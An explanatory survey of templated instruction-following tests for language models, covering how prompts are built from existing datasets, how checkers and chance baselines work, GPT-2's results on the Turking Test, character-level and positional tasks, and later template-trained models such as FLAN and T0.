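# Templated instruction-following tasks for language models: how they are built from existing datasets and what they measure

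## What a templated instruction-following task is

A templated instruction-following task tests how exactly a language model carries out an instruction, rather than how much it knows or how well it writes. Each prompt combines the same instruction, such as "Write the 5th word of the following sentence", with a different sentence, passage or question from an existing dataset. For this example, a researcher inserts each of a few hundred sentences into the template, sends the prompts to the model, and checks the responses with a short program.

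In the notation of *The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020), *I* is the fixed text, or template, *x* is the text that goes into the blank, and *I_x* is the resulting prompt. Here, *x* is called the source text, the collection it comes from is the source dataset, and each finished prompt is an instance. A template may have further blanks for parameters, such as the number 5 above. The designer also needs a rule, either a function that computes the correct answer from *x* and the parameters or a test that any response passes or fails. The program that applies the rule is the checker, and a model's score is the share of instances the model gets right.

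A model may give a wrong response because it misinterpreted the instruction, because it lacks a required skill, such as telling nouns from verbs, or because the instruction was oddly worded. The response may also contain the right answer in a form that the checker rejects. Most of the effort in designing these tasks goes into distinguishing these causes.

### Models, decoding and exact match

A language model is a program that takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it to predict the next token in huge text collections. A model with only this training is a base model. As Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) describe in *Position*, instruction tuning continues next-token training on texts that each pair an instruction with a good response. Special markers separate the two, and only the response counts towards the training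 error. Developers usually follow this with training on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected.

The difference matters because a base model that receives an instruction may simply continue it, for instance with more instructions, since a list of exercises is plausible text. Chan and colleagues call this the instruction-following confound, since it makes little sense to say that a model failed a task it never attempted. In their own template, one prompt reads "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and its twin changes the second sentence to "Sam made dinner." Across 7,600 such pairs, most of 13 base models tended to complete both prompts with the clause that the second sentence had not repeated. That completion is valid logic in the first prompt and a fallacy in the second, but a simple copying pattern would produce both.

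The difference between base and instruction-tuned models is less clear when the prompt contains worked examples. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that the base version of LLaMA3-70B solved 95.4% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K dataset, against 91.5% for the instruction-tuned version. However, each prompt contained eight worked examples, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of twenty attempts was correct, advantages that a base model doesn't get from a bare template.

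To turn probabilities into text, software picks a token at each step. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, which removes chance from the choice but doesn't fully guarantee identical output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one prompt through the model Qwen3-8B alone and then in a batch of eight copies, and the outputs first differed at the 58th token. The likely cause is tiny rounding differences, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. A 400-word response has many more points where this can happen than a one-word answer.

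Exact-match scoring accepts a response only if it is the same string as the expected answer, usually after light cleaning. For example, *KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) strips surrounding spaces and quotation marks before comparing the two. "The 5th word is Tuesday" is therefore wrong when the expected answer is "Tuesday".

### Building instances from one sentence

The template *Write the nth word of the sentence "x".* can be applied to the source text "The committee met on Tuesday afternoon." With *n* = 5, the prompt is *Write the 5th word of the sentence "The committee met on Tuesday afternoon."* The checker splits the sentence at the spaces, drops the full stop and returns the fifth item, "Tuesday". The sentence has six words, so it yields only six instances of this template.

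Other templates, which also appear in Efrat and Levy, ask for nouns, sometimes with a condition that narrows the answer:

| Instruction | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| List all the nouns | committee, Tuesday, afternoon |
| List all the nouns that start with a vowel | afternoon |
| List all the singular nouns | committee, Tuesday, afternoon |
| List all the plural nouns | (nothing) |

The last row has no answer. The designer can drop such instances, as Efrat and Levy did, keeping 689 of the 1,200 combinations of 100 sentences and 12 conditions. But then no remaining instance tests whether a model would invent a noun when there is none to find. Alternatively, the designer can keep the instance and define an empty answer by adding "If there are none, write 'none'." This adds a second instruction to the template, which a model can fail separately.

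The row for singular nouns has a less obvious fault. Every noun in the sentence is singular, so a model that ignored the word "singular" would still get full marks.

### Three uses of the method

In the noun and word tasks, the model must report something that is already in the source text. This takes little skill, and a program or a careful reader can determine the correct answer, so a failure is fairly direct evidence that the model did not follow the instruction. However, the model could also fail because it miscounted words or misidentified nouns.

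A designer can also start from a dataset that comes with answers and change how the model must give them. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) takes labelled datasets, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and keeps one template per dataset while varying the verbalizer, which is the mapping from labels to the words that stand for them. The model might have to label a positive review "positive", the meaningless "foo", or "negative". Murthy and colleagues did something similar with multiple-choice questions, requiring the model to print the correct answer in capitals, for example, or backwards. When the model must reverse the answer, a wrong response may come from choosing the wrong answer, reversing it incorrectly, or both. To distinguish these errors, they computed in advance the outputs that typical mistakes would produce,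 such as the right answer left unreversed or a wrong answer correctly reversed. They could classify about 80% of errors by matching responses against these outputs.

The remaining use constrains the form of the response but not its content. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts around 25 types of output constraint, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. These prompts have no single correct answer, so the checker tests whether the response has the required property and ignores its accuracy and quality. This works only for properties visible in the text. An instruction to read each file individually, an example from *The Compliance Gap* (2026), can't be checked this way because the finished output looks the same whether or not the model followed it.

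### Design choices and the errors they cause

A templated task starts with a source dataset, which can cause problems if its texts themselves look like instructions. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, told models to rewrite, proofread or translate texts that contained questions. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model, succeeded on 81% of the rewriting instances when the text was a mathematics problem, but on none when it was a passage followed by a comprehension question. Models given such passages tended to answer the question instead. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found the same problem in newer models. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its line about answering A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right. On 118 of 120 prompts, the most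 probable first token from Qwen3-4B was an answer letter. Deleting the quoted line removed the effect on the three Qwen3 models in that experiment. A scorer that compared only the probabilities of the permitted forecasts would have missed the error and rated the model as a poor forecaster.

A carelessly worded instruction can have two correct answers. "The 5th letter" of the committee sentence is "o" if spaces do not count and "c" if they do. To prevent this, Murthy and colleagues rewrote each instruction until they all got the same output when following it by hand. Even when the wording is clear, a high score on one phrasing may reflect skill at that phrasing alone, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Using several phrasings helps, but someone then has to decide that they mean the same thing. *JudgeSense* (2026) audits its twenty templates for matching answer sets and reversed meanings, but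 still lists their equivalence as an assumption.

Parameter values are easy to generate in bulk. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), each class of instruction has a checker, and a sampling function draws any values the instruction needs. Bad values produce instances that are impossible (the 9th word of a six-word sentence), combine requirements that are hard to meet together (five paragraphs in under 20 words), or are satisfied by almost any response. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the model must use under 487 words to say who built the first artificial ice rink. The response they print is about ten words long, so it passes without showing whether the model took the limit into account.

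A related problem arises when an instruction's condition applies to only some source texts. For example, an instruction to add one to the correct answer if it is a number changes "12" but not "none of these". Murthy and colleagues score the unaffected instances separately. A single score for all instances would mix the ability to carry out an operation with the ability to leave an answer alone when the operation does not apply.

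The answer format affects how many correct responses are marked wrong. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, models lost marks for writing "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb". After the developers converted items to a choice from a list, one class of failures fell from 168 to 77. But one converted item jumped from 0% to 96% correct, and they acknowledge that the list may have made it easier. The limit on response length also affects scores. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B to eight tokens per response on GSM8K, it got 0.08% correct; with 1,024 tokens, it got 93.18%.

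The scoring rule can change a result about as much as the choice of model. Verma took one frozen set of 1,319 responses and extracted the answers in three ways. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%, taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for phrases like "the answer is" gave 54.59%, because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. Parsing can also affect the scores of current frontier models. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest built on linguistics puzzles, better parsing raised one Claude Opus score from 61.0 to 75.1. Lenient scoring can also accept responses that break the instructions. Zhou and colleagues report a loose score that also accepts a response if it passes after its first line is removed, which forgives a harmless "Sure, here it is:" but can also bring an overlong response under its word limit. *Script Fragmentation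 and Format* (2025) uses a helpful safeguard, a separate count of responses that do not begin with a valid answer. A high count suggests a format problem, whether or not the model could solve the task.

A score is hard to interpret without a chance baseline, the score that guessing would get. With *m* equally likely labels, random guessing gets 1/*m* of the answers right on average. For open answers, the baseline can be a fixed guess. On the *n*th-word task, Efrat and Levy found that always writing "the" scored 6.4%, while the 2019 model GPT-2 scored 2.0%. The baseline rises if a researcher tries several wordings and reports the best score, and *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) shows how to calculate it. Let *F*(*k*) be the probability that one random guesser gets at most *k* of *n* questions right. The probability that *t* independent guessers all do so is *F*(*k*)^*t*,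 and the expected best score follows from that distribution. For 100 two-way questions and ten wordings, it is nearly 58%, compared with 50% for a single wording.

Scores below chance are also informative. A model that scored 10% in the swapped-label tests of Li and colleagues would clearly be able to sort the reviews but would keep writing the usual label. For output constraints, the natural baseline is the same prompt without the instruction. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports such a check for an instruction to mark functions with a particular comment. Coding agents added the comment to 67.7% of functions with the instruction and to none of 524 without it, so essentially none of the compliance was accidental. With a ban on commas or a generous word limit, some outputs would probably comply even without the instruction.

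### What fixed templates offer and what they give up

The obvious reason to use templated tasks is their low cost. Li and colleagues built 10,800 instances from nine datasets, using twelve verbalizers for each dataset and 100 examples per combination. The existing labels supplied every correct answer, so no human had to grade a response. The stronger scientific reason is that templates let researchers control how prompts differ. If two prompts differ only in one label word, a consistent gap in scores between them has to come from that word. Requests collected from real users almost never come in such pairs.

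Instructions from real users have a variety that templates lack. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) introduces RealInstruct, a dataset of such instructions, with 302 test instructions that carry an average of 3.5 constraints each. The paper judges them too open-ended for rule-based checking and uses a language model to grade the responses, but that grader can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues added constraints to base prompts, had a model rephrase them, and edited the results by hand. Their prompts read less alike than templated ones, and a program can still check the responses. But two of their prompts differ in topic, phrasing and constraint, so a difference in score between them could come from any of the three.

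## 2020: The Turking Test and its tasks on words, nouns and characters

Amazon Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where researchers pay people small sums for short tasks, such as writing a question about a paragraph. These workers, known as "turkers", produced many well-known language datasets by following little more than a page of instructions. Efrat and Levy's Turking Test, named after them, gives a language model nearly the same instructions and checks whether the model can do the task.

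It was unusual to expect this of a model in 2020. Researchers normally taught a model a new task by training it on thousands of labelled examples or, once GPT-3 appeared that year, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Efrat and Levy argued that instructions can do more than examples because they can include examples and also rule things out. They had applied for access to GPT-3 in June and were still waiting when they wrote, so they tested GPT-2, a 2019 base model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

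### The crowd workers' tasks

SNLI is a dataset for testing whether a system can tell if one sentence follows from another. Its workers read the caption of a photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. For SQuAD, workers read a paragraph from Wikipedia and wrote questions whose answers appear word for word in the paragraph. For NewsQA, workers saw only the highlights of a news article and could ask about those or anything else the article would probably cover.

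Efrat and Levy stayed close to the original instructions but had to replace the web forms' boxes and buttons with lines of text, such as "Write questions about them:". Without these lines, GPT-2 scored 0% on all three tasks. For each task, they picked 100 source texts (captions, paragraphs or highlights) that human workers had found easy. After greedy decoding got nothing right in early trials, they generated five outputs from each text with nucleus sampling, which picks the next token at random from the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities reach a chosen total, here 0.9. Ten college graduates then judged the 500 outputs for each task.

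The judges followed lenient rules. GPT-2 rarely produces the token that ends a text, so even a good answer tends to run on into irrelevant text. The prefix rule therefore counts an output as valid if its opening part is a valid answer by itself. The introduction rule permits a lead-in such as "Here are the nouns of the sentence:". For each task, Efrat and Levy also reported the result from whichever decoding method scored better. Before the experiments, they revised every instruction over several rounds, testing it on a few source texts, and kept the version on which GPT-2 did best. They also made the workers' job easier by accepting the three SNLI captions in any order and without labels, and by requiring only three SQuAD questions, with no answers.

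| Task | Outputs that followed the instructions | Form-consistent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.4% | 12% |
| SQuAD | 0.2% | 6% |
| NewsQA | 4.2% | 22% |

The scores in the middle column correspond to two, one and 21 accepted outputs out of 500 per task. The judges agreed on 98% of a sample of outputs, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because two judges who rejected every output would agree 100% of the time.

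Form consistency, in the last column, is a more lenient measure of whether GPT-2's output was at least the right kind of response. An output *o* is form-consistent if it could be a correct response to the prompt *I_x\** for some source text *x\**. For example, given the caption "Five children are playing a video game," GPT-2 wrote one sentence about a man walking, one about a man in a blue hat walking and one about a man sitting on a bench. These sentences don't fit the caption, but the output is form-consistent because, for an imaginary caption about a man walking in a hat, the first sentence is certainly true, the second possibly true and the third false. In random samples of 50 outputs per task, most outputs failed even this test. In the SQuAD sample, 94% of outputs would not have been correct for any reasonable Wikipedia paragraph.

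GPT-2 did better on NewsQA than on SQuAD. Efrat and Levy suspected that NewsQA was easier because almost any sensible question on the topic is a valid output. The worked example in the NewsQA instructions, which the SQuAD instructions lack, may have helped, but the SNLI instructions contain one too, and GPT-2 scored only 0.4% there.

The Turking Test also examines 150 GPT-2 outputs from each task. Often GPT-2 had just continued its input. It continued the source text in 24% of the NewsQA outputs, for instance by adding more highlights to the list, and in 17% of the SNLI outputs. In another 19% of the SNLI outputs, it wrote more instructions. In 38% of the SQuAD outputs, every question was either unrelated to the paragraph or general enough to suit any paragraph. Some outputs were about the example in the instructions. Given highlights about the auction of a rhinestone-studded glove, GPT-2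 asked about the personality of Sarah Palin, the politician in the NewsQA example.

The NewsQA instructions forbid questions with "why" and most questions with "how", because their answers are not short. GPT-2 wrote at least one such question in 49% of its outputs. Efrat and Levy took this as a sign that it does not follow even superficial restrictions. However, they didn't run the same prompt without the ban as a baseline, so the 49% doesn't show whether the ban had any effect.

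### Listing nouns under twelve conditions

The second set of tasks is much simpler. Efrat and Levy took 100 sentences from the diagnostic part of GLUE, a collection of language tests, and asked GPT-2 to list all the nouns in each. In a harder version, GPT-2 had to list only the nouns that had specified values for two of three properties: case (starting with an uppercase or lowercase letter), sound (starting with a consonant or vowel) and number (singular or plural). There are three possible pairs of properties, each with four combinations of values, which gives 12 conditions.

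The table applies all 12 to the sentence "The committee met on Tuesday afternoon." The last column shows which part of the condition a model could ignore and still give the right answer.

| Condition | Answer | Part a model could ignore |
|---|---|---|
| lowercase, consonant | committee | neither |
| uppercase, consonant | Tuesday | consonant |
| lowercase, vowel | afternoon | lowercase |
| uppercase, vowel | (none) | |
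| singular, lowercase | committee, afternoon | singular |
| singular, uppercase | Tuesday | singular |
| plural, lowercase | (none) | |
| plural, uppercase | (none) | |
| singular, consonant | committee, Tuesday | singular |
| singular, vowel | afternoon | singular |
| plural, consonant | (none) | |
| plural, vowel | (none) | |

Seven of the twelve conditions have an answer for this sentence, and the other five are excluded. The sentence is typical, since Efrat and Levy kept 689 of the 1,200 possible instances, or 57%. But only one of the seven, the first row, requires a model to apply both properties.

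The prefix rule makes this problem worse. A model that ignored the condition and listed the nouns in order would write "committee, Tuesday, afternoon". That list starts with "committee", the correct answer to the first row, and with "committee, Tuesday", the correct answer for singular nouns that start with a consonant. Read literally, the rule accepts the whole list in both cases. GPT-2 scored so low that this leniency cannot have helped it much, but a better model could get credit for conditions it never applied.

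GPT-2 listed all the nouns correctly for nine of the 100 sentences, most of them short. When the task added a condition, its score fell to 3.5%, or about 24 of 689 instances, and did not differ significantly between conditions. These scores are for greedy decoding. With nucleus sampling, GPT-2 got nothing right in either version of the task.

Efrat and Levy saw the fall from 9.0% to 3.5% as more evidence that GPT-2 struggles with restrictions. Some of the fall may come from the choice of instances. A sentence with many different nouns satisfies more of the conditions, so it supplies more of the 689 instances. Such sentences tend to be long, and GPT-2 mostly succeeded on short ones. A fairer comparison would use only the nine sentences whose nouns GPT-2 could list, and measure how often it still succeeded once the instruction added a condition.

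### The nth word and the nth character

Listing nouns takes some knowledge of grammar, but for the last two tasks Efrat and Levy wanted instructions that a programmer could carry out with one line of Python. They used all 832 sentences of the GLUE diagnostic set and asked for one position in each, up to the 20th word or the 40th character. The templates were *Write the nth word from the sentence "x"* and *Write down the nth letter from the sentence "x"*.

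| Task | GPT-2 | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| nth word | 2.0% | 6.4% ("the") |
| nth character | 1.3% | 13.8% ("e") |

GPT-2 scored below a fixed guess largely because it often didn't answer with a single word or letter. It repeated the sentence or the whole prompt in 46% of outputs on the word task and 59% on the character task. In samples of 50 repetitions from each task, 96% of those on the character task began with the sentence, while none on the word task did. Efrat and Levy concluded that tiny changes to an instruction can have a large effect on GPT-2's output. Their two templates differ in only a few words, but one of these is "down", which has nothing to do with the difference between words and characters.

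The character template also leaves it unclear whether spaces count, as in "the 5th letter" of the committee sentence. Efrat and Levy first wrote "character" but switched to "letter" because GPT-2 did better with it. They never asked for a position that held a space, which suggests that they counted spaces as positions. The wording that worked best for GPT-2 was therefore not the clearest, but GPT-2 did so badly that the ambiguity can explain little of its failure.

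### What GPT-2's failure shows

GPT-2 did not do what the instructions said, but the reason is harder to establish. The instruction-following confound applies here, since GPT-2 was a base model and many of its errors look like continuations of the prompt, such as extra highlights at the end of a list. Base models still have this problem. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models, ten of them base models, on spelling questions. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the larger models tended to continue the sentence instead of answering, so Acharya and colleagues measured the models' own answers only on prompts with three worked examples. GPT-2 had no worked examples except those inside the SNLI and NewsQA instructions.

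Efrat and Levy carefully tuned the wording of their instructions to give GPT-2 its best chance, which makes its failure more convincing. But they reported only one wording per task, so their results don't show how much the score depended on it. To use wording as a control, they would have had to run several versions of each instruction on the full set of source texts, including some that asked for something else.

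The most serious gap in "The Turking Test" is that it didn't check whether GPT-2 had the required skills. A control could have given GPT-2 several sentences, each followed by its fourth word, and then a new sentence. If GPT-2 had continued the pattern but failed the written instruction, the instruction would have been the obstacle. If it had failed both, it probably couldn't find the fourth word however anyone asked. Researchers have since run similar controls on question datasets, mostly from 2024 onwards.

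Efrat and Levy thought that a larger model, or one trained on instructional text, might do better, but also that models might need some connection to the world beyond text. Researchers developed larger models with instruction tuning from 2021. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) gave later models the instructions that the SNLI workers had received and had each model write captions for a third of the SNLI training set. The new captions shared few words with the human ones, so the models weren't reciting SNLI from memory. By then the worry was whether machine-written captions, like human-written ones, contain giveaways that let a classifier guess the label without reading the original caption. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) frames this as a question of whether models can replace crowd workers. It also cites an estimate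 that 33–46% of the workers on one summarization task were probably already using a language model.

### Letters inside tokens

The character task involves a difficulty that the word task mostly avoids, because a language model doesn't receive letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and passes the model a number for each one. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "linguistics", which becomes "ling", "u" and "istics", or 3321, 84 and 7592. The model can't tell from the number 7592 that "istics" starts with an "i", so it has to learn this from its training texts.

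Models learn a good deal about spelling. Each token number maps to an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a word's letters from these numbers. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time for three 2024 models, and did steadily worse on later letters. According to earlier work that Acharya and colleagues cite, GPT-2's embeddings contain enough information to spell up to a third of its vocabulary. GPT-2 would therefore probably have failed many of the character instances even if it had followed the instruction.

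Models can also spell a word correctly and still fail at questions about its letters. Xiong and colleagues found that Gemma2-9B, a 2024 model, spelled 97.4% of 814 single-token words correctly. But when they asked whether a given letter appeared in a word, it often answered yes when the letter was absent. For some letters, these false positives outnumbered correct detections by more than ten to one. Llama3.1-8B went through "hello" letter by letter, correctly marked each letter as not being an "a", and then concluded that "a" was the fifth letter.

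This comparison gives the same model the same word in two different requests, a control that Efrat and Levy lacked. Gemma2-9B could clearly spell the word, and the question about a letter is easy to understand, so neither missing spelling information nor an unclear instruction explains the errors. The model apparently failed to use the spelling to answer the question. Putting spaces between the letters raised the median probability of the correct first token by 143% on 1,000 words.

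In *Large Language Models Lack Understanding of Character Composition of Words*, Shin and Kaneko (2024) ran the same types of task on characters and on words to find out how much of the trouble comes from letters. For example, models had to replace every "h" in a sentence with "x" in one prompt, and every "the" with "X" in its counterpart. They tested four models on 100 prompts per task, using text from Wikipedia. The table gives GPT-4's results. The first four rows are F-scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. The last two rows are accuracy.

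| Operation | Characters | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the words that contain a letter, or the sentences that contain a word | 0.595 | 0.926 |
| Inserting | 0.368 | 0.625 |
| Deleting | 0.277 | 0.578 |
| Replacing | 0.558 | 0.991 |
| Reordering | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.59 | 0.98 |

Humans scored at least 0.97 on every character task. GPT-4 made almost no errors when replacing and counting words, so its results on the character versions of these tasks suggest that letters are an obstacle. Reordering is an exception, perhaps because the internet contains many anagrams. But the word-level scores for inserting and deleting are also poor, and these tasks usually specify a position. When Shin and Kaneko asked for the seventh word from the end of "The Great Pyramid of Giza is one of the Seven Wonders", the four models gave four different wrong answers. Tokens can hardly explain these errors,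 so locating a position seems to be a separate difficulty.

An experiment in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) supports this. Each templated prompt contained five worked examples followed by a request for the first, second or fifth character of a random string. All the models did well on the first character, but none could reliably find the fifth in strings of 256 characters or more. The fifth character is in the same place however long the string is, and a person would ignore the rest.

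Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, tested the token explanation on a much larger scale. They sampled 175,000 strings from a text collection, evenly spread over lengths of 4 to 10 characters, and put them into four templates. Two templates asked for a count, either of a given letter or of the different characters in the string, and two asked for the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. The seven models, the newest from late 2024, averaged 77% on counting a letter, 48% on counting different characters, 44% on the first occurrence and 32% on the last. GPT-4o did best, with 71% overall.

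Uzan and Pinter then checked which properties of a word went with wrong answers. When a model had to count a letter, the number of tokens the tokenizer had split the word into had almost no correlation with getting the answer right (−0.05 on average). The length of the word had a stronger negative correlation (−0.21), and the number of times the letter occurred had the strongest (−0.31), so models made more mistakes when there was more to count.

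When GPT-4o had to locate a letter, however, the best predictor of an error was the length of the token containing that letter, with correlations of −0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last. This makes sense if a long token hides the order of its letters. But a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in GPT-4o's results, and the effect almost disappears for Mistral-7B, the smallest open model.

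Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) give tokenization a larger role in *SyntaxBench*. They asked eight open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, to count the characters in English words and random strings. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. They attribute this drop to tokenization, but words with that many tokens are usually also long, and Uzan and Pinter had already found that long words are harder.

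Larni and colleagues' comparison of English words with random strings of the same length is better evidence. A tokenizer cuts random strings into smaller pieces, about 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English. If models mainly had trouble with unfamiliar text, random strings would be harder. Across all tasks and models, the difference was significant in 25 of 197 comparisons, and random strings were easier in 23 of these. Small tokens therefore seem to help, although most comparisons showed no clear difference.

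### Positions and letters in the models of 2026

The current task most similar to the nth-word task is in *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). They give the model a short list of letters or words and ask for the item at a given position, such as the 3rd from the beginning or the 2nd from the end. Each letter is a separate item in the list, so the task doesn't depend on spelling. They include three worked examples in each prompt to make the task and answer format clear, and they separately ask how many items there are to check that the model can count them.

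Counting was easy for all but the smallest models. Qwen3.5-9B counted every list correctly. On lists of 20, it also found 83.9% of items by their position from the beginning, and larger models came close to 100%. But Qwen3.5-9B found only 16.1% when counting from the end. Frontier models had milder versions of the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last letter of a four-letter list 27% of the time. A four-letter list is far shorter than the sentences GPT-2 was given, and the worked examples leave little doubt about what the instruction means, so a lack of skill best explains these errors.

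Reasoning before answering helped the larger models. With up to 256 tokens of reasoning, the average score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 63% to 94%, while the smallest models improved little or got slightly worse. Additional training on position questions improved all four small models that Zhang and colleagues tried it on.

Mid-sized open models still do very poorly at finding text by character position in long texts. The hardest task in Larni and colleagues' study gives two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words and asks for the text between them. The best of the eight models tested, GPT-OSS-20B, got 6.75% right, and no other model exceeded 0.5%. But most of the larger models scored above 90% on simpler tasks, such as deciding whether a word contains a given letter. The study did not test frontier models.

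Counting letters became the best-known character task because chatbots kept miscounting the r's in "strawberry". One famous word makes a poor test, since companies can train models on it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents evidence that they have, and shows that small changes to the question could still make leading models answer wrongly in November 2025. TechRadar (2026) reported that in April 2026 the official ChatGPT account announced that ChatGPT could finally count the r's in "strawberry", and users promptly found that it failed on "cranberry". Researchers can avoid this problem by using a template, which they can fill with as many new words as they need.

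In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small open models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, all released in 2024, scored close to 33% on such templates, about the same as random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was, which is similar to always writing "the" on the nth-word task.

For newer commercial models, the result depends heavily on whether they work through the word before answering. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, asked six models five letter-counting questions, 100 times each, first with the reasoning setting off and then with it on high. Three of the questions used invented words. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%. GPT-5.4's score for counting the w's in "waspbewwy" rose from 0 out of 100 to 100 out of 100. The question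 was the same in both cases, so GPT-5.4 understood it and could count the letters, but it couldn't produce the number immediately.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 100% even with reasoning off. Halimeh and colleagues read the responses and found that this was because both models usually spelled out the word in the visible answer, so they still worked through it step by step. GPT-5.4 did this in only 5% of its answers with reasoning off, and GPT-5.4-mini almost never did. The checker may have inflated the scores of models that spelled words out, because it accepted any answer in which the correct number appeared as a separate word. An answer that numbered the letters one by one could have passed even with the wrong total.

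These results also affect how to interpret the CharBench scores. Uzan and Pinter told the models to reply with only the final number. This makes answers easy to check, but to comply, a model without hidden reasoning has to skip spelling out the word, the step that seems to make the count reliable. A model that spelled out the word anyway might have found the right number, but the exact-match checker would have marked it wrong.

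## 2021–2023: Replacing, negating and removing the instruction

Efrat and Levy had guessed that a model trained on instructional text might do better than GPT-2. Within a year, two groups had trained such models on existing datasets that they turned into templated instructions. From then on, researchers used templated instructions for both training and testing.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and wrote ten templates for each dataset (*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, 2021). Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of classifying one. They trained a base model with 137 billion parameters on the templated datasets to produce FLAN. To test it on one type of task, they trained a separate copy without any datasets of that type. Without any worked examples,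 FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, though that count uses whichever FLAN template did best on separate development data.

For *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues had collected 2,073 templates for 177 datasets from volunteers by publication. Each template pairs an input, such as "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", with a rule that turns the dataset's label into an answer, such as "yes", "maybe" or "no". Their 11-billion-parameter model, T0, matched or beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from task types it had not been trained on. They reported the median over all templates rather than picking favourable wordings. They also removed templates that required counting or numerical indexing, so T0's training left out instructions like "Write the 5th word".

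*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) stayed closest to the Turking Test. Its 1,616 tasks came from 88 contributors, who reused the instructions originally given to crowd workers where they could. Task definitions average 57 words, against 8 for FLAN templates. Wang and colleagues trained a model called Tk-Instruct on 757 English tasks and tested it on 119 others, scoring its responses with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The 11-billion-parameter version scored 62.0, compared with 52.1 for OpenAI's much larger InstructGPT and 30.2 for Tk-Instruct's base model.

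Scores had risen, but nobody had shown that the models used the meaning of the instructions. Sanh and colleagues wrote that they "remain agnostic" about this. Wei and colleagues trained two other versions of their model, one on bare inputs and outputs and one on inputs labelled only with a dataset name, and both did substantially worse. However, the version trained on bare inputs received instructions only at test time, so the unfamiliar format could explain its lower scores.

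### Irrelevant, misleading and empty templates

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, kept the source texts and replaced the instruction. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. They wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds before running the evaluation, so they could not adjust the wording to fit the results. The table shows each kind applied to the premise "The committee met on Tuesday afternoon" and the hypothesis "The committee met", for which the correct inference answer is "yes".

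| Template | Text added to the two sentences | Answer from a model that obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that…? | yes |
| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as…? | no |
| Extremely misleading | Is this a sports news? | no |
| Irrelevant | a remark about boiling bonito flakes | undefined |
| Empty | nothing | undefined |

Webson and Pavlick scored every response against the inference answer, whatever the template. A model that follows the template as an instruction should therefore do well on templates that describe the inference task and badly on misleading ones.

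Webson and Pavlick used the models in three ways, and the results of each need to be interpreted separately. In the zero-shot tests, the model received the template and no solved examples. For most of the few-shot tests, they trained the model further on 4 to 256 labelled examples, all in the same template. OpenAI's quotas limited how much they could train GPT-3 this way, so they put 16 solved examples in its prompt instead. The next table shows where instructive templates scored significantly higher than each of the other kinds. T0++ is a version of T0 trained on more datasets.

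| Model and use | Irrelevant | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 (3 billion), zero-shot | no | no | no | yes |
| T0 (11 billion), zero-shot | yes | no | yes | yes |
| T0++ (11 billion), zero-shot | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| T0 (3 billion), trained on 4–256 examples | no | no | yes | yes |
| T0++ (11 billion), trained on 16 examples | no | yes | no | yes |
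| GPT-3 (175 billion), 16 examples in prompt | no | no | no | yes |

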